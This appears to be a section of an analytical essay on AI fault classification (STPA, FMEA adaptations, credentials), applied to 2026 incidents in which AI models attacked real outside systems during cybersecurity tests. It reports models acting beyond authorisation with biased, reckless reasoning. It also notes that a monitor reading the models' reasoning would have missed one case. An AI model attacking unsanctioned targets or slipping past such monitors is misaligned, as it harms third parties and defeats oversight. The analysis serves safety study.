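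The objection is stronger against lists of component faults than against the 2004 taxonomy, which also treats the whole car as a system. In the exit example, the car has a specification fault because nobody required the recogniser to check which lane a sign applies to. The misunderstanding about the reactor is also a specification fault. Bloomfield and Rushby count Ariane 5 as a system failure, and the taxonomy can class it among development faults once the system boundary includes the whole rocket. They add that system failures often result from drawing the boundary too narrowly.

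But the taxonomy can classify the missing lane requirement only after somebody has found it. A *hazard analysis*, which starts from the harm, is a better way to find it. In Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers diagram who or what controls the system and ask when each control action would be dangerous. "Accelerate to the displayed limit" is dangerous whenever the limit belongs to another road, even if no component has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

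Engineers first use the hazard analysis to identify the dangerous action and its possible causes, then classify each cause to decide on a protection. A false "80" may come from the weights, the cropping code or the missing lane requirement. To address the missing requirement, they add a sixth claim to the assurance case, that the displayed limit applies to the car's own lane, and support it with evidence from drives past exits. Neither the hazard analysis nor the classification guarantees a complete list. Bloomfield and Rushby still concentrate on component failures, because they consider current AI unreliable enough to cause many accidents by itself.

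### Misconfigured evaluations in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These disclosures led to a dispute about what the fault was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers three incidents with three Claude models in tests from an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around a model in a test.)

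Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), that test also involved Irregular. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) puts the company's word "misconfiguration" in quotation marks and questions Meta's safeguards, its isolation of the test, its detection of unusual behaviour and its rules for who may authorise weaker protections. The office is thus looking for faults in how Meta organised its tests, of which a wrong network setting would be only one.

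The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, and Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But the misconfiguration is hard to classify as a single fault. Anthropic also blames a misunderstanding with its partner, which suggests an interface mismatch between instructions written for a closed network and an environment with an open one. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, which is a specification fault.

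The models' behavior after they gained access is a separate question. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of this assessment in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and attributes two problems to the models: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm in pursuit of the task. The company concedes that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

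The main evidence comes from replays in which Anthropic changed what a model could see. Claude Mythos 5 acted much the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, Anthropic had found it somewhat reassuring that a research model stopped by itself, but that model carried on in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

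In a further case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that when the case was replayed, Mythos 5 began an attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models in similar conditions. Since the conditions were similar, the difference most likely lies in the weights. The replays all start from a single point in one run, so they do not show how often the models would misbehave elsewhere.

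There are at least two faults, as with the exploit and the unchecked buffer, and closing the connection repairs only one. The other remains in the weights and can cause harm wherever a model has legitimate access to the internet. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and additional safeguards are active.

The attribution also affects what the companies have to do. If the fault is in the test environment, the partner and the company have to isolate the network, and they can test it to show that it is isolated. If the fault is in the weights, the developer has to retrain the model and test every new version. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's charge that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and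 later retreated from this. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave the misconfiguration as the cause after the September assessment. Most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in the answer, though Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

The incidents also provide some evidence about learned guards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But one kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. The guard made the same error as the model it was guarding, which is the danger in the arrangement Bloomfield and Rushby reluctantly accept.

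### Origin, location and trigger in new proposals

The dispute would have been easier to settle if each report had recorded where a fault came from, where it was and what set it off. Recent proposals for AI reliability cover only some of these details.

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI and try to overcome its focus on components. They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network or organisation around it. They find all four in the cybersecurity incidents. The levels show roughly where a failure lies, but a single column for "typical causes" mixes origins with triggers. For poorly calibrated confidence, the column lists a mismatch in the training objective, which is an origin, while for drift it lists new users and sensors, which are closer to triggers.

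Their row for failed containment during an evaluation lists reduced safeguards (a deliberate decision), unintended network access (a fault in the environment) and an overlap with real targets (a circumstance that can trigger a failure). The row omits the model's tendency to continue, although Pan and colleagues describe it elsewhere. They also want logs that link each failure to the exact version of the system, its actions and the repair. An investigator could often reconstruct the trigger from such a log.

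Shaw proposes recording what engineers know about a system in *credentials*, each with an attribute, a value, a degree of credibility and a provenance. For the recogniser, one might be "error rate, 0.8 per cent, high, test in the first country". A team could use the provenance to find the claims that a change affects, because it shows where the evidence came from, but it does not show the origin of a fault. Shaw also calls for a field guide that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and other features. The guide would be more useful if it also listed the classes of fault each technique can find.

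Separate fields for the Claude incidents could look like this:

| Fault | Origin | Location | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection | Misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner | Test environment | A model looks beyond the fictional network |
| No stated limits on targets | Omission by the people who wrote the instructions | Instructions | A real system comes within reach |
| Biased reasoning and recklessness | Unknown | Weights | Real systems come within reach during the task |

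Anthropic searched its training process for the source of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, so the origin should be recorded as "unknown". An investigator filling in a form with only one field for the cause would probably write "misconfiguration" and consider the investigation finished.
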